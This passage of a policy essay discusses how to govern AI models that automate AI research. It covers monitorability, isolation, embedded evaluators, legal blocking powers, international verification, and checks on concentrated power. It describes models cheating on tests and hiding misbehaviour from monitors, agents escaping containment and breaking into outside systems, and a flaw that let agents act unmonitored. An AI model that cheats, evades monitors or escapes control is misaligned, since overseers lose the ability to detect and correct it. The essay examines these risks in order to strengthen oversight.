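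Comparing the successor with a model built without Heron would help only a little, because two training runs can differ for many harmless reasons. Larkfield also probably couldn't afford a second full-size model. It would do better to give Heron a smaller role, such as suggesting experiments and speeding up low-level code, and keep people in control of the successor's training goals and safety tests. This would slow research, but Larkfield would have much less to prove.

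A safety case can also look sound until people use the model. In *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), OpenAI describes giving some employees access to a model trained for long tasks. The model failed in new ways that OpenAI's tests hadn't caught, so OpenAI paused access and used the failures to build better tests. Those failures would have invalidated any case that relied on the original tests. If a model were building its successor, the developer might not discover such a failure until the successor was finished.

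### Why monitorability?

Monitorability is how well people or other systems can tell what a model is doing, and why, from its reasoning and actions. For example, OpenAI considers a model more monitorable if it writes down its intention to cheat than if it leaves that intention out. Altman and Brockman's first capability threshold and Pachocki's first loss limit both make monitorability a condition for going further.

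The argument for this condition is that much of the other evidence depends on it. If overseers can't follow what a model is doing, a clean record could mean either that the model behaves well or that it hides its misbehaviour. Developers can also measure monitorability before anything has gone wrong.

Imagine that Larkfield gives Heron and its successor 500 opportunities each to cheat. Heron cheats 50 times, and the monitors catch 45 cases, or 90%. The successor cheats only 20 times, but the monitors catch 12 cases, or 60%, so Larkfield misses eight instead of five. The successor would do better on a test of behaviour alone, but a rule that monitorability must not fall would hold it back. That rule would also have counted against GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI found harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol.

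The measurement includes only the cheating Larkfield knows about. If a model never cheated during tests, Larkfield would have to instruct it to cheat, and a model following that instruction might hide less of its cheating than one that cheats without being told to.

Research agents also produce far more text than people can read, so developers need AI to monitor the agents. The outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face break-in had the same problem. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that they spent six days on site and had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents. One of them, Ryan Greenblatt, found that the agents' work was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. Even if a model's reasoning is readable, it may not be read by anyone competent to judge it.

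Even excellent monitoring wouldn't make research slower, so this condition can supplement a limit on pace but can't replace it.

### What OpenAI says it does now

OpenAI relies on different protections at each of the three stages in its account of 18 November.

During research, OpenAI trains frontier models without live internet access and isolates them from the rest of its systems. It tests the isolation by having teams of its strongest models try to break out. OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring at this stage because it can't yet count on the model's alignment.

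Internal use is riskier because employees need the model to do practical work. According to IT之家, they can give it access to the wider internet and the company's Slack messages, code and internal infrastructure. OpenAI then relies more on the model's alignment, controls on what it may do, and real-time monitoring of every internal use that involves tools. A safety case for automated research would therefore have to rely on alignment, even though the evidence for it is still fairly new.

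After release, OpenAI relies on similar protections and monitors frontier models in most external settings. It measures monitorability during training and before deployment. OpenAI could make monitorability a condition of deployment by publishing a minimum score and holding back any model that falls below it.

There is some evidence that the monitoring works. OpenAI replayed the records of the Hugging Face incident through its newer system, which raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped and more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face, according to Business Today. But OpenAI already knew about that attack when it expanded the system. In September's incident, which was a fairer test, the system flagged the breach within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but staff took hours to stop the run.

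Outside reviewers also found serious weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring system. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, each sent one researcher to OpenAI for a pilot review between 21 July and 11 August. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the researchers found a way for agents to take hundreds of actions without being monitored. OpenAI told them it had fixed every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but the researchers hadn't verified this. A safety case that relied on the July system would have looked stronger than it was, and OpenAI might not have known without the review.

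### Evaluators inside the companies

An embedded evaluator is an independent assessor who works inside a developer with access like an employee's. Amodei committed Anthropic to the idea in September, and Altman promised that OpenAI would match it. Both companies have started, on very different terms:

| Evaluator | Task | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Audit models and safety practices | No access to customer data, legally privileged information or, in general, model architecture |
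| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Find out whether models could secretly work against OpenAI, and whether OpenAI would notice | Four months, with agreed models, periods and questions |
| METR at OpenAI | Look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Only that run, to begin with |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Assess OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks, with no public results about models used only internally |
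| Goodfire at OpenAI | Study models' internal workings during training | Works mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's own researchers |

Anthropic's arrangement is closer to what the two chief executives promised. Six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic can't veto what they publish, but it can require redactions in narrow categories agreed in advance, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks the redactions were justified. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* explains that Anthropic is wary of sharing its architecture because evaluators may also work for other companies. Even METR staff who work with Anthropic on other projects can't see the six employees' work.

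Anthropic's redactions to METR's November report showed that narrow categories can still cover a lot. An outsider needs details of training and computing power to judge whether a fast transition has begun, but those details are commercially sensitive.

Apollo can see relevant code, training data and unfinished models at OpenAI. OpenAI may withhold information for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, and may limit the supporting evidence that Apollo publishes, according to Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026). OpenAI agreed not to hide findings merely because they are unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

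Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, complained that only two of the four assessors seem free to talk to employees and none can read OpenAI's Slack. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations, that assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the approved list, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them. Mowshowitz thinks the assessors are credible and their work is valuable, but points out that none of them will check whether OpenAI keeps its safety commitments.

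The work could still improve OpenAI's safety cases. Apollo will test four claims: that training didn't reward subversion, that demanding tests don't provoke it, that models haven't attempted it in internal use, and that people could detect the reasoning behind it. The claim about detection supports the one about internal use, since finding no attempts means little if the monitors couldn't have seen them.

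None of the announced terms allows an evaluator to stop a training run. Anthropic compares its arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators place examiners inside the largest banks, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). Anthropic admits that the comparison is imperfect, and the differences are large. A bank can't choose its regulator or remove its examiners, and the regulator can order the bank to change its practices. METR works at Anthropic by invitation, and its main power is to publish.

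### Testers with the power to block

Amodei wants a law that would go further by requiring companies to assess the risks of a new frontier model before training it or using it internally, as well as before release. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would then test the model, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), which also reports that Anthropic has begun assessing the risks of its internal training and use. If the risk were unacceptable, the government could follow a defined procedure to block internal training and use too, according to the summary in Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026).

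This would fill two gaps in the current frameworks, since the assessment would come before a model could speed up research and the chief executive wouldn't make the final decision. Anthropic's June proposals also called for compulsory outside testing in four areas, including automated research, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*.

How a model is blocked matters as much as who can block it. In June, Amodei compared his plan to aircraft safety, where a plane can't enter service until it passes inspection. But under a draft bill that Anthropic shared with some congressional offices, the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal court to block a dangerous model and support the request with an independent evaluator's assessment. Mowshowitz quotes the company's explanation in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable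 and Troubling*. If the court took 60 days to rule and the company could use the model in the meantime, research at five times the normal pace would make ten months of progress before the ruling. A better law would keep the model out of research until the model passed inspection, and let the company go to court if the agency was unreasonable.

Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, doubts that anyone could specify a risk report that a determined company couldn't game. He also asks who would audit the reports and decide whether they were good enough. Embedded evaluators are part of the answer, because they could check a report against internal records and what employees tell them. They would be more credible if a public agency assigned them. Experts told Reuters that Anthropic and OpenAI currently choose their own reviewers.

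### Agreements between companies and states

OpenAI's September proposal for international standards includes shared measures of progress towards self-improvement, human oversight rules that would trigger an immediate review, and common procedures for classifying and reporting incidents. InfoCom reports that OpenAI wants to build on the existing network of AI safety institutes and names bodies in ten countries, including Britain, Japan and India but not China.

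Shared measures would be useful even if governments adopted nothing else, because outsiders could compare Google's pace with Anthropic's. But an immediate review doesn't slow anything unless the reviewer can order a company to wait.

Employees of AI companies called on governments to pace frontier AI development in an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". Fist, Khan and colleagues at the Institute for Progress, a think tank, respond cautiously in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*. They think there is good evidence of rapid progress towards fully automated AI research, but they are less sure how much this automation would speed up AI or whether pacing would do more good than harm. If pacing becomes necessary, they would define thresholds at which automated research probably poses severe risks. Companies that crossed one would get incentives to move resources from the riskiest research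 to safety work or to spreading the benefits of existing AI.

Companies would accept that more easily than a halt, but a company close to superintelligence might reject almost any incentive. The more urgent part of the plan is preparation, especially technology that would let parties who don't trust each other verify an agreement.

Verification is the hardest part of any deal. When Anthropic suggested a global mechanism to slow or pause AI in June, it cited treaties on intermediate-range missiles as a loose model and said leading companies would need a credible way to show they had slowed down, according to Scientific American. Inspectors can count missiles and find large data centres, but a company can switch the same chips from answering customers' questions to training a successor model within a day. Inspectors would have to know what the chips were doing without learning enough to copy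 it.

The United States and China have taken a first step. In a footnote to his November essay, Amodei welcomed the White House's work on a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. Axios reported in September that the two governments had also agreed to hold a dialogue on superintelligence. A hotline would help if an AI agent escaped and attacked systems in the other country, but it would be less useful in a fast transition, which might produce no incident to report until very late. The two governments could also commit to notifying each other when research at any of their companies passes an agreed pace, though neither would have much reason to believe the other's figures without verification.

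### Security before the threshold

A limit on one company achieves little if someone steals its model and ignores the limit. Most frameworks tie stronger security to a capability threshold. In 2025, for instance, Anthropic planned to add protections once a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher, according to NBC DFW's *Anthropic announces updates on security safeguards for its AI models*.

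That is too late for a model that a thief can improve. Heron scored below Larkfield's threshold on its first test, but exceeded it once engineers gave the model better tools and more time. Someone who stole Heron after the first test could have done the same, without any further training. Before training each model, Larkfield should therefore have in place the security that the model's successor will need. Anthropic's decision to delay pretraining, partly to protect its models' weights, follows this logic.

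Companies also have to protect their research ideas. Weights are huge files, so a company can guard against their theft by restricting and monitoring how much data leaves its systems, but an employee can memorise an important algorithm and take it to a rival. Amodei's testing rules would include simulated attacks on the protections for both weights and ideas. Evaluators add to the risk because more people have access, but companies can manage this. In the pilot at OpenAI, for example, the visiting researchers used company devices that never left the building.

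### Checks on whoever holds the system

If security is good enough that nobody can steal a superintelligent system, the company or government that built it could be the only one with access. That developer could use the system to find weaknesses in rivals' computers, plan political campaigns or design weapons, and nobody else would have a comparable system to help them resist.

A safety case showing that a model behaves well wouldn't address this. Suppose Heron's distant successor does exactly what Larkfield's chief executive orders and explains its reasoning clearly at every step. It would pass tests for alignment and monitorability even if the chief executive ordered it to help them take control of the country.

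Few of the existing proposals deal with this danger. Fist and colleagues warn against creating a regulator that someone could misuse to concentrate power in a few companies, which is a narrower concern. Anthropic's recommendation that the industry adopt controls that bind even the chief executive is more relevant, but Anthropic doesn't commit to achieving this alone. OpenAI's board has a safety committee that can delay releases, according to Tweakers' *OpenAI versterkt toezicht met interne commissie die AI-releases kan blokkeren*, but delaying releases wouldn't stop a company that wanted power over others, because it could keep its best model to itself.

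Larkfield could make this kind of misuse much harder by requiring several people from separate parts of the company to approve any large-scale use of its best model. It could also keep records that executives can't alter and give outside evaluators access to them. The evaluators should also test for hidden loyalties, in case someone has trained the model to favour one person. Larkfield would have to set up these controls before the system existed, because afterwards the people they restrained would have the world's most capable adviser to help get around them.

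Governments need similar restraints. Amodei worries about authoritarian states, but a democracy with the only superintelligent system could also misuse it. Courts and elections restrain a government largely because it depends on officials, soldiers and police officers who can refuse illegal orders. A government that could replace many of them with obedient AI would be much harder to restrain. If a state ran a superintelligent system, its legislature and courts should have their own evaluators inside the programme, with the right to see how officials use the system and the legal power to suspend that use.
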